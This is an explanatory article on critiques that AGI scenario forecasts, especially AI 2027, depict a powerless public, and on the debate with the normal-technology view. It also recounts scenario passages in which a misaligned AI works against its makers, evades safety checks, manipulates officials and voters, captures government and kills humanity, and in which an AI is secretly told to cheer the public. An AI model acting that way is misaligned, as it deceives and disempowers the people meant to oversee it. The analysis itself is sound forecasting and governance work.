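# Critiques of the passive public in AGI scenario forecasts

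## Scenario forecasts of AGI and the charge that their publics are passive

A scenario forecast is a dated, concrete story of how the development of artificial intelligence might go, meant as a prediction that readers can later check. The best-known example is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published in April 2025. It runs month by month from unreliable AI assistants in mid-2025 to machines that surpass every human at the end of 2027. US Vice President JD Vance referred to it in an interview within weeks. Some critics object more to how it portrays people than to how it portrays AI. In the scenario, executives, senior officials and AI systems make the decisions, while voters, courts, unions and most countries have little influence.

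Such stories are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled humans. Definitions vary, and the forecast dates vary with them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, by the RAND researchers Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), instead defines AGI by "economically valuable work". Language models drafted that report under human direction. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best human at every intellectual task. In *AI 2027*, it arrives less than a year after the first superhuman AI programmer because of an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems doing AI research.

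AI 2027 measures the intelligence explosion with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company gets as much algorithmic research done in a week with AI help as it would in a week and a half without. In the scenario, the multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 10 in June and about 50 in September, when each week brings roughly a year of algorithmic progress. It keeps rising because each better system speeds up the research that produces the next one. AI 2027 estimates that better algorithms account for only about half of normal AI progress. The rest comes from more computing power, which keeps growing at its usual pace, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall progress about fivefold.

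### Why a story, and how the authors wrote it

The AI Futures Project publishes probabilities by year, but it argues for writing a story as well because claims about the future are often too vague to be wrong. It says that having to write down what happens in each month makes the writers notice questions and connections they had missed, and lets other people judge years later who was right. Kokotajlo also uses the story to measure the pace of events. He described the procedure in August 2026, when Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) revised their forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. It involves writing a detailed trajectory, waiting, checking whether events are roughly following it and, if they are, working out how fast they are moving compared with the story. That month, the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving at about 70–90% of the scenario's speed.

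In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that a specific statement is less likely to be true than a vague one, so he and his co-authors aimed for as much plausibility as their level of detail would allow. They defend the exercise as worth doing even if a particular hypothesis is unlikely, and compare it to the US military gaming out a war over Taiwan. Sarma and colleagues make the same comparison and advise planners to use AGI forecasts to structure scenarios without waiting for agreement on the odds. They also note that decision-makers tend to neglect forecasts, partly because knowing that an event has a 20% chance of happening is little help in judging whether a given action would change that chance. A single storyline has the same problem because it follows one set of choices, and readers have to guess what would have happened if somebody had behaved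 differently.

*AI 2027* has one fork, which leads to a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. Its authors wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started again. They say they weren't steering towards any particular outcome. They reached the "race" ending first and found it the most plausible. They added the "slowdown" ending, from the same branching point, because they also wanted to depict a more hopeful outcome. Neither ending is a recommendation, since their stated goal is predictive accuracy. Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the whole scenario in a livelier style.

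The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, role-playing games in which participants act out a developing crisis, and on comments from over 100 people, including dozens of specialists in AI governance and dozens in technical AI work. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page gives different totals of over 30 exercises and hundreds of reviewers. A session lasts four hours and has 8 to 14 players. It opens in the scenario's April 2027, when an American company has already built a superhuman coder and China has already stolen a copy. The team starts there because it is the last point in the scenario that feels to them anywhere close to a robust prediction. This starting point is reasonable for exploring what governments do next, but players must take the two preceding years as given, so they can't test what the public might have done during that time.

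### The plot

OpenBrain, a fictional company that stands in for whichever American firm is ahead, builds AI mainly to speed up its own research. China gathers its best researchers and much of its computing power around a rival, DeepCent, and in February 2027 steals the weights of OpenBrain's Agent-2, the numbers that make up the trained system. Agent-3 soon codes better than any human, and by September Agent-4 outdoes every human at AI research. Agent-4 is also misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its makers tried to give it, and OpenBrain's safety staff find troubling signs of this. In October a whistleblower leaks their memo to the New York Times, an outcry follows, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company and government representatives. With DeepCent only two months behind, the choice is whether to keep using Agent-4 or return to a weaker system. In the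 race ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4. AI spreads through the government and the military, robots multiply, and the AI kills all humans with a bioweapon. In the slowdown ending, the United States pools the computing power of its leading projects, brings in outside researchers and ends up with a superintelligence aligned to the committee. This gives the committee power over the fate of humanity, which it uses in a way that is largely good for the world.

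The authors were more confident in their forecast up to the end of 2026, which mostly extends measured trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. In the story, AI then takes about a year to go from being a competent research engineer to being better than all humans at all tasks. They thought this could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster.

### What the authors now expect, and when

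The title suggests more confidence about the date than the authors had. In a note added in November 2025, they explained that 2027 was their modal, or most likely, year at publication, and that their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster's median is the date by which they think arrival is as likely as not. It can fall well after the mode when the forecast has a long tail of later dates. For example, a forecaster might give 2027 a 15% chance and spread the rest over several decades, with a smaller chance for each other year. 2027 would be their most likely year even though they thought there was an 85% chance of it being wrong. Lifland told AXRP that Kokotajlo's median was close to the scenario's timeline when the writing began, but Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030 when the scenario came out.

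The forecast dates have since moved later, then earlier again. At the start of 2026, the authors expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and put superintelligence at 2034, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. By April, Kokotajlo had moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its entire human programming staff.

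In their latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The main reason for the change in their forecast was an estimate by METR, a research nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic is now progressing about twice as fast as before, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI, five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. A speed-up that large by November had a chance of under 4% in even the most aggressive version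 of their model, which was less than three months old.

This argument relies heavily on one report. The report warns that it was published in a hurry and may contain modelling errors, though it says these probably wouldn't overturn the conclusion. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, so outsiders can't check it. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) agrees with the direction of the update but puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Still, critics can no longer dismiss the scenario on the ground that its dates have already failed, and if those dates are even roughly right, a public that wants to intervene has very little time.

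### What the critics mean by a passive public

Social scientists object that the scenario focuses on a company and two governments, leaving ordinary people, courts and unions at the edges. Activists object that organised people achieve too little in it, a practical concern for them because they are asking others to join in. A third objection comes from proponents of the normal technology view, the position of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that AI will change society at the pace of earlier general technologies, with institutions shaping it. On this view, diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use by firms, governments and households, limits the pace of change and leaves institutions time to respond.

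Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, made a point similar to this last one in early 2026, arguing that enormous inertia in the real world will delay any complete social change (HotNews.ro, *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*, 2026). He may well be right, but inertia is not the same as an active public. A hospital that takes five years to buy new software slows AI down without anyone intending it, whereas a town that refuses a permit for a data centre has made a decision. Inertia among customers also does little to stop an intelligence explosion inside one company, on its own computers.

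"Passive" could mean several things, and much of the argument gets easier once they are apart. Four questions do most of the work:

1. Does the public know what is happening?
2. Does it hold a view?
3. Does it act?
4. Does its action change the outcome?

A public counts as passive here if its reactions don't change the outcome, even if it notices what is happening, objects and protests. *AI 2027* includes hostile opinion polls, a street protest and a political backlash, so the charge that its public is passive has to mean that none of these changes the course of the story.

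Whether people act on a view depends partly on salience, which is how high the issue ranks among their concerns. When the AI Futures Project graded its predictions in August 2026, its biggest error was on public salience, because the survey it had chosen as a measure showed no progress. The group wondered whether the survey was a poor choice, since AI seemed to them much more salient than a year before. On that one measure, though, the scenario had overestimated public interest in AI, which is awkward for critics who say its public is too passive.

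To change the outcome, people who act also need leverage, the ability to impose consequences that a company or government cannot avoid or outwait. A company can wait out the embarrassment of a Saturday demonstration by Monday, but a court order that halts construction of a data centre costs money every day until somebody complies or wins an appeal.

The charge of passivity contains two claims that need different evidence. The descriptive claim is that the text shows a passive public, which anyone can check by reading it. The predictive claim is that a real public would not be passive, which requires evidence about how voters, judges, strikers and foreign governments behave, and how quickly. Showing that the people in *AI 2027* are powerless doesn't refute the scenario, because the prediction may be correct. To some extent, the AI Futures Project set out to predict this powerlessness. Its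 takeaways from the story include warnings that the public will likely be unaware of the best AI capabilities as superintelligence approaches, and that a small group of company leaders and officials will make the pivotal decisions with little oversight.

The AI Futures Project conceded one of the critics' points in its August update. Its supplementary materials had implied an adjustment for non-technical slowdowns, such as government intervention, but in practice the team "hadn't thought much about this" and some members had assumed the opposite. The project now states that its forecasts hold only if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so the dates don't indicate whether the public could slow it down. The project evidently believes that somebody could, since the November post calls for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

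## What the public does in AI 2027 and in other scenarios

The American public appears in AI 2027 more often than the charge of passivity suggests, usually for a sentence or two between longer passages about chips, training runs and Chinese spies. Most of these mentions describe what people know and think, and some describe what they do. Whether their actions change anything depends on the scenario's ending.

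### From the first protest to the leak

In AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's scenario, the public first protests in late 2026. The stock market has risen 30% that year, the job market for junior software engineers is in turmoil, and many people fear that the next wave of AI will take their jobs. These fears lead to a protest of 10,000 people in Washington, which the scenario covers in half a sentence. Nobody in the story responds to it, and the next paragraph is about the Defense Department quietly expanding its contracts with OpenBrain. People worried about their jobs are still protesting against AI in 2027, but the scenario mentions this only in a footnote.

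In January 2027 the public starts to know less about the AI it is protesting, because OpenBrain does not release its new system, Agent-2. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland say that 200 of the company's researchers and 50 officials know its full capabilities. The officials come from the White House, the Departments of Defense and Energy, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the US AI Safety Institute. The list also includes several Chinese spies but no judges or members of Congress, so the Chinese government knows more about Agent-2 than the Senate does. OpenBrain cites the danger of its models as a reason for not telling the public about them.

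In AI 2027, by February the executive branch is basically the only actor that can still stop OpenBrain. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue in a footnote that Congress and the courts couldn't do it because they are too slow, too divided or too deferential to the President, and too out of the loop. They give no further argument, though much of the later plot depends on this claim. If they are right, anything the public wants has to go through the White House, where tech industry leaders are advising the President against nationalising the company. The footnote also mentions that the White House can help OpenBrain by pre-empting state legislation, which would close off another route for the public.

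In July, OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and weaker version of the system it has had since March, and announces that it has achieved AGI. OpenBrain's net approval among Americans is −35%, with 25% approving, 60% disapproving and 15% unsure. Americans still think of AI as a Big Tech plot to steal their jobs, though 10% consider an AI a close friend. AI 2027 describes the public conversation as confused and chaotic. People object to losing work, but the plot depends on a different danger growing inside OpenBrain, a system whose goals nobody can check.

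The American companies trailing OpenBrain also push that month for immediate regulation to slow it down, but they fail because the President already backs OpenBrain. An angry electorate and several very rich companies therefore have a common opponent a few months before a presidential primary season, yet nobody in the story tries to bring them together. Such a coalition might well have failed too, but critics have omissions like this in mind when they complain that the public serves only as background.

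In August, White House officials know that AI is deeply unpopular, with OpenBrain's net favourability falling towards −40%. They also believe that they will lose catastrophically to China if they stop developing it. So they "placate the public with job training programs and unemployment insurance", point to the booming stock market, and then focus entirely on the arms race. A few lines later, the AI Futures Project uses the same verb about the hawks, whom the administration placates with tighter chip export controls and wiretaps on OpenBrain's employees. These measures affect the race itself, whereas those for the public compensate for its effects. In both endings, politicians repeatedly respond to Americans' unhappiness about AI by giving them money.

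### October 2027

In AI 2027, Americans first learn about Agent-4 through a leak to the New York Times. The leak covers evidence that Agent-4 may be working against its makers, as well as its ability to help build bioweapons and automate most white-collar jobs. The public, already suspicious, reacts strongly, and Chinese and Russian propaganda bots encourage the backlash. About 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem, enough to put it at the top of Gallup's list. Unemployment has risen by just one percentage point in a year, so mass joblessness can't explain the reaction.

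Congress finally acts too, sending subpoenas to administration officials, OpenBrain executives and members of the alignment team. Many legislators, especially in the opposition party, say that stopping AI is their top priority. The public and Congress are both fairly active up to this point, but they then have no further part in the decision.

The White House sets up the Oversight Committee by amending OpenBrain's existing government contract, so Congress has no vote on it. Public anger may have hastened this, but AI 2027 says officials were already nervous before the leak. They had been repeatedly surprised by the speed of progress, and they worried about a private company becoming too powerful and about job loss. The only group that clearly changes the administration's mind in October is OpenBrain's own staff, whose protests save the chief executive from being replaced.

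Worried researchers then tell the committee that Agent-4 may be misaligned and that continuing to trust it risks an AI takeover. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is two months behind. Nobody argues that most Americans want the project stopped, or that Congress might cut off its funding. Ten people then vote, and the story splits into two endings.

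### After the vote to race

The clearest case of public passivity in AI 2027 is in the race ending. Members vote six to four to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain truthfully tells the public that it is adding safety measures, but these only remove the warning signs. In November, China's leader offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause AI development. Most of the American public supports negotiating, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why the country should stop when it is winning, and he agrees with them.

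After that, the public has few ways left to oppose AI. By the end of December 2027 the economy is ballooning, politics has become "friendlier and less partisan", and the few people who warn that Agent-5 is gathering power look like cranks. AI 2027 describes this as probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future. In 2028, AI takes people's jobs, but AI systems in government manage the change so skilfully that people are happy to be replaced. By 2029, those who are still frightened can enjoy the entertainment or post angry messages that nobody reads. In 2030, the AI wants to expand its factories into areas where humans live. According to the scenario, this would have sparked resistance earlier, but the AI now gets permission easily because it has captured government and the media.

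The AI Futures Project says AI 2027 would make sense even without superhuman persuasion. Agent-5 could be only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, it says, because many important people already believe the case for trusting Agent-5 and everyone has other things to worry about. This claim is more interesting than one about mind control because critics can test it against what lobbyists have and haven't managed to do in the past. But it fits a little awkwardly with later passages in which suspicious people "mellow out" after long talks with a machine that is lovable and wise. It is also easier to believe about the committee and the President than about 330 million people.

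AI 2027's account of the public is weakest between October and Christmas. In October there is a massive backlash, and many legislators want above all to stop AI. Within about ten weeks the country is optimistic and Congress is no obstacle. AI 2027 gives some reasons: the economy is growing fast, there are wonderful new apps, and earlier scares about bioweapons and disinformation came to nothing. But it doesn't explain what happened to the subpoenas. No executive testifies, no congressional committee publishes Agent-4's test results, and no opposition politician builds a career on the scandal. When powerful members of Congress reappear in December, they are using Agent-5, which trades favours among them. The race ending also covers all of 2028 without mentioning that year's presidential election. Readers can find an explanation for each omission, such as the slowness of investigations or the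 politicians' reliance on Agent-5's advice, but AI 2027 doesn't provide one.

### After the vote to slow down

In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. The AI Futures Project gives two reasons, "immense public pressure" and the members' own fear of misalignment. Two votes have changed sides, and because of them humanity is still alive at the end of 2030. The public therefore helps change the outcome in at least one ending of AI 2027.

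AI 2027 still gives the public a limited role. The leak, the backlash and the subpoenas come before the scenario splits into its two endings, so they are the same in both. Public pressure is enough to sway the committee in one ending but not in the other, and AI 2027 doesn't explain what made the difference or what the pressure consisted of. Nobody threatens to impeach the President, block a budget or shut down a data centre, so the committee members don't obviously face consequences they couldn't outwait. They may just be frightened by how angry people are. Real officials do sometimes give way for that reason, but it is weak evidence that the public has leverage.

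Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in a footnote that this ending was harder to write than the first, because this time they were trying to reach a good outcome from a rather difficult situation. Public pressure succeeds in this ending, where they needed something to go right, but fails in the first, which they wrote by asking what would happen next. Their best guess in April 2025 was therefore that the public would get angry but its pressure would fail.

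After the vote, people remain dissatisfied, and the public mood turns increasingly against AI, though people can't agree on a complaint. Some want AI shut down completely, some want to race faster, and activists talk about a universal basic income and open-source models. Congress passes a few payments for displaced workers, similar to the COVID payments. Meanwhile, the President uses the Defense Production Act to put the rival companies' computing power under OpenBrain, and a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials decides what the AI is for. Congress doesn't choose the committee's members, and the public knows little about them.

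In AI 2027, AI is voters' top concern in the presidential primaries by March 2028, and mostly "they want it to stop". All the candidates promise a safety net, toughness towards OpenBrain's leaders and some combination of beating China and staying safe, but none promises to stop AI. A month later OpenBrain has a superintelligence. Some of its own researchers beg for more time but don't get it, because DeepCent is close behind. It's strange that no candidate in a two-party system with a furious electorate takes the most popular position. Perhaps fear of China rules it out, as AI 2027 seems to assume, but an insurgent candidate running against both parties' donors is plausible in American politics.

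The election in AI 2027 provides one good example of the public constraining the people in charge. The Oversight Committee could use its AI as the best campaign adviser in the world, but its members don't all support the same candidate, and they decide to give both major parties equal access. Some act out of idealism. Others are influenced by an implicit threat that someone will blow the whistle, and expect that Congress, the public and the courts would react badly to a committee that picked the next president. Nobody has to protest, because the members can foresee what would happen if they were caught. AI 2027 describes a mechanism for public influence here, but not for the vote that saves the world.

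In May the government releases a smaller version of its superhuman AI with instructions to improve public feeling about AI. AI Futures Project adds in a footnote that the public isn't told about these instructions. In July the American and Chinese AIs negotiate a treaty. The White House learns the real terms, while the public gets what AI 2027 calls a decoy. Both governments sign partly because public opinion favours a deal, so the public again has some influence, though it doesn't know what the agreement contains. Americans are delighted with the treaty, and the Vice President, who was trailing badly in March, takes a five-point lead.

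The Vice President's opponent raises the right question, which is who should control the AIs. People ask about this at town halls, and the opponent argues for Congress instead of an unelected committee. The Vice President replies that Congress would be much too slow. The public is mostly "mollified", and he wins easily in November. Voters therefore had a real choice about who would govern the most powerful technology in history, and they chose the committee after half a year of talking to an AI secretly instructed to cheer them up. AI 2027 also credits real improvements, including more openness from the administration and a slower arms build-up, so it would be unfair to say that the AI stole the election. The scenario leaves readers to judge how free the choice was.

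By 2029 everybody has enough, a tiny circle of people controls the AIs, and the AI's skill at public relations smooths over "a lot of possible dissent". Around 2030, protests bring down the Chinese government in an uprising that superintelligent AIs have spent years planning. Similar events take place in other countries.

### Three other scenarios

*Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, covers much of the same ground as AI 2027, which links to it, and gives the public even less to do. Aschenbrenner thought that perhaps a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI laboratories, understood what was coming. He expected the US government to recognize it late and to be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In his account, Congress mainly provides money. Ordinary people eventually notice what is happening,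 along with the rest of the world, while in AI 2027 they are at least polled. The essays are now more than two years old and are best read as an early statement of the national-security version of the story.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann and colleagues describe a different route. They hypothesize that humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government. This would require no secret project, sudden leap in capability or AI that plots against its makers. They argue that states look after their citizens partly because citizens vote, but also because states need people to work, pay taxes, staff offices and fight. Governments know that these people can refuse. If AI does the work and AI companies provide the revenue, refusal does the state little harm. Elections may continue, but citizens have less and less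 leverage to back them up. Competition keeps the process moving, since a firm or country that insists on using slower and more expensive humans falls behind one that doesn't.

Revolt is the public's traditional last resort, and it has often succeeded because soldiers or police wouldn't fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-run security forces to remove that check. In an AI 2027 appendix on how someone might seize power, the AI Futures Project similarly argues that once an army of AI-controlled drones and robots is stronger than the human army, what human soldiers are willing to fight for no longer decides who rules. The scenario's good ending, the slowdown, also describes gradual disempowerment. It compares the America of 2029, where almost all government revenue comes from AI companies, to a poor country sitting on giant oil fields.

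Kulveit and colleagues explain the public's passivity, while AI 2027 mostly reports it. Their public may be well informed and quite active, but it loses because the things it can withhold are worth less every year. The obvious reply is that this takes time, and that early on workers, taxpayers and voters still have all their old power and can use it to protect themselves. Whether they would depends on whether they noticed soon enough and could agree to accept the disadvantages of falling behind. The paper describes a mechanism but gives no timeline, so it can't settle that question, and strictly speaking it isn't a scenario forecast.

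The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh also rejects the idea that things could go badly wrong only through a single dramatic takeover. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) contrasts "decisive" risks, such as a sudden seizure of power by a superintelligence, with "accumulative" ones, in which smaller harms build up and interact. Manipulation, surveillance, cyber insecurity, economic disruption and the loss of trust weaken a society until it collapses under a shock it would once have survived. The public is central to this scenario because the harms wear away its trust and its ability to cooperate, but it still does little. People notice the separate harms, but a population that no longer trusts its news or its institutions is badly placed to organise a response. Kasirzadeh offers this as a thought experiment to show that such a path is coherent, and does not estimate how likely publics are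 to fail to correct course along the way.

The table sets out the answers for AI 2027 first, then for the other three.

| Passage or work | Does the public know? | Does it hold a view? | Does it act? | Does that change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, late 2026 | In part | Fears for jobs | Protest of 10,000 | No |
| AI 2027, July–August 2027 | Knows the released model, not the best one | Net approval of −35%, then falling towards −40% | Protests over jobs during 2027, in a footnote | Wins job training and unemployment insurance; the race goes on |
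| AI 2027, October 2027 | Yes, after the leak | 20% name AI the top problem | Backlash; Congress issues subpoenas | May hasten the Oversight Committee |
| AI 2027, race ending | Less and less | Mostly favours talks with China; later content | A few dissenters | No |
| AI 2027, slowdown vote | Yes | Hostile, divided on the remedy | "Immense public pressure" | Yes, with the members' own fears |
| AI 2027, slowdown ending in 2028 | In part; gets a decoy treaty | Mostly wants AI to stop, then optimistic | Votes | Helps keep the election fair and the treaty popular; AI development continues |
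| Aschenbrenner | Late | Barely described | Barely | No |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Possibly | Yes | Yes, with fading force | Less each year |
| Kasirzadeh | Sees separate harms | Growing distrust | Too divided to respond well | No |

### How far the descriptive charge holds

Critics would be wrong to call the Americans in AI 2027 ignorant or indifferent. They dislike OpenBrain from the first time they are asked, and they react to the leak about as fast as anyone could. Critics would be right that these reactions change nothing before the fork or in the race ending, except some welfare spending and perhaps the timing of the committee. But public reactions do affect the slowdown vote, which is the most consequential decision in the work.

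The public was not passive merely because the committee cast the vote. Officials sign the laws and treaties that mass movements win, and nobody calls those movements passive. It is fairer to criticise AI 2027 for never showing how the pressure worked. The scenario says that the pressure was immense and helped to sway two of the ten committee members, but not who organised it, what they threatened to do or why the same anger achieved nothing in the other branch.

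A stronger criticism is that AI 2027 is an elite-centred story, in which company leaders, senior officials and AI systems make every decision that matters. This is true of the whole race ending and of the slowdown ending except for the 2028 election, when voters decide to leave the elite in place. The public is no more powerful in the other three works, though Kulveit and colleagues at least give a reason for its weakness that readers can dispute. AI 2027's own explanation, in the footnote about Congress and the courts, is mainly speed and secrecy.

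## Speed and secrecy: whether institutions could react in time

In AI 2027, Congress and the courts are too slow to stop OpenBrain, and too few people know what it has built. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect institutions to have decades to react. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the public in AI 2027 looks helpless mainly because the scenario gives it no time.

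### Why slow diffusion would help

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new AI method to a changed society into stages that run at different speeds. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. People and firms then adopt the products, and during diffusion workplaces, laws and habits change to suit them. The first stage can advance quickly for years while very little happens at the last. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan used software as an example. The language model comes first, then a code editor built on it, then people who make simple apps for themselves, and finally software tailored closely to each user.

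Safety concerns slow the adoption of AI most where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting which defendants will reoffend, and most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. A sepsis prediction tool from the software company Epic shows why hospitals might be cautious. It did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet recognized the condition. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration often enforce such caution, and the EU's AI Act adds strict requirements for high-risk uses.

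Organisations are slow to adopt new technology even when nobody's life is at stake. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, electricity barely raised measured productivity. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Generative AI appeared to spread faster, since 40% of American adults had used it by August 2024. But most of them used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

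Narayanan and Kapoor also think the outside world limits how fast AI can learn to do useful things, even with better algorithms. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, but it took over two decades because they practiced on real roads. Companies hold a lot of knowledge that nobody has written down, and societies won't let an AI run thousands of experiments on patients or on tax policy.

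The law can slow diffusion further, and sometimes reverse it. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators adopted new rules, including circuit breakers that halt trading. The self-driving car company Cruise lost its licence, and Narayanan and Kapoor believe this was a big part of why it fell behind its more careful competitor Waymo. Institutions changed the course of a technology in both cases, but something had gone wrong in public view, and the damage was small enough for regulators to learn from it.

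Narayanan and Kapoor reject technological determinism, including "the notion of AI itself as an agent in determining its future". In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that a long causal chain links better AI to its effects on society. Benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, so individuals, firms and governments get many chances to intervene along the way, and the speed of development matters less. They think this would be true even if AI began improving itself.

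This shows that institutions would have an opportunity to react, but not that they would take it. A legislature could have 20 years to regulate AI in hospitals and spend them on other things. Narayanan and Kapoor don't deny this, and describe their view as a prescription as well as a prediction. Still, a public with 20 years can make mistakes, lose elections and try again, which the public in AI 2027 has no time to do.

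### The reply: the research happens inside the company

Scott Alexander and colleagues replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, arguing that the most aggressive users determine how fast AI spreads and that the two had looked only at the most cautious. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but one study found that 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without asking their institutions. Another found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

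Narayanan and Kapoor think such figures make ordinary uses sound reckless. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, but for tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. They also note that almost a year after ChatGPT got "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, less than 1% of users chose them on any given day. It isn't surprising that the two sides disagree about 2027, since they also disagree about how fast AI is spreading now.

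AI 2027 doesn't depend on doctors adopting AI quickly, however. Alexander and colleagues say that most of their argument depends on fast adoption by three groups: the AI companies, the government and the military. The companies face little regulation, employ people who are extremely good at using AI and can use a new model as soon as they have it. That is enough to drive the intelligence explosion, so slow adoption in hospitals wouldn't delay OpenBrain's research. Once a company has superintelligence, Alexander and colleagues expect it to use the AI to get past the remaining obstacles, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

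Some evidence suggests that government is adopting AI quickly too. In one survey, 51% of government employees said they used AI daily or several times a week. In 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies, a step AI 2027 had placed in late 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor don't directly address the military, because their essay explicitly excludes military AI as too secret and too unusual to cover. This is a serious gap, since the scenario they dispute is about an arms race.

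Alexander and colleagues think the main disagreement is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then builds better AI still. Narayanan and Kapoor hardly discuss it because they don't believe it would lead to superintelligence. They say that an AI can improve its own design, but that this doesn't remove the external bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful systems. In 2025 they also thought that researchers were nowhere close to achieving recursive self-improvement. But they acknowledge in a footnote to AI as Normal Technology that their whole thesis might be wrong, and is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves it.

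Both positions could be right, which would be bad for the public. In May 2027 of the AI Futures Project's scenario, OpenBrain hasn't released its best systems, which gives officials some time before people start losing jobs. Slow diffusion would have the same effect. If firms take ten years to reorganise around AI, most people will keep their jobs and see little reason for alarm while research speeds up inside one company. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about the economy, and the public could still find out too late. In a related objection, *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) grants that institutions may absorb AI slowly, but argues that this is a fact about institutions and doesn't make AI an ordinary technology.

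Narayanan and Kapoor would have a stronger argument if they treated a company's use of its own AI as deployment. Agent-4 is dangerous in AI 2027 largely because OpenBrain trusts it with the company's cybersecurity and with designing its successor. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend monitoring, audits and "least privilege", the rule that a system should have access only to what it needs for its job. These measures would make sense inside OpenBrain, but somebody would have to require them, and a law that applies only when a company releases a product would come too late. In the scenario, OpenBrain has promised to show its models to Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it defines deployment as release to outsiders, so the institute doesn't see Agent-3.

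### What both sides agreed in November 2025

Narayanan and Kapoor later set out what they agreed on with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, who co-wrote AI 2027, in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), published in the magazine Asterisk. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen still expect AI to transform the world within a decade, while Narayanan and Kapoor still expect gradual, year-on-year improvement. All five accept that AI will behave like a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, if it does. They expect AI to have an economic effect comparable to the internet's. They also expect AI to reach the ceiling of existing ability tests by 2028, but say this would not mean that it can do the corresponding jobs.

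The policy points matter more for the public. Kapoor and colleagues agree that nobody has solved alignment, so safety can't depend on training alone. They want to keep AI from controlling critical systems by itself. They want developers to be more transparent and submit to independent audits, and governments to build enough expertise to follow what is going on. They also want to prevent unmonitored recursive self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor signed on to this last point even though they think the speed of development matters less than deployment, which suggests they take a secret intelligence explosion seriously enough to want someone watching for one.

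Both sides expected AI to keep failing at routine real-world tasks until at least 2029. A year later, Lifland and his colleagues on the AI 2027 side thought that AI might well be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor may turn out to have been right to keep the original forecast, but the two sides no longer agree on much about the near future. They still agree about secrecy, and that agreement doesn't depend on whose timeline is more accurate.

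### Whether investors would pay for a year behind closed doors

Even if the decisive research happens inside a company, it still costs a great deal of money, and its funders may want to see results. In April 2025, Anton Leicht argued in his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, that very fast AI progress tends to slow itself down because start-ups become large, less nimble corporate suppliers, customers use up computing power that researchers would otherwise have, and society pushes back.

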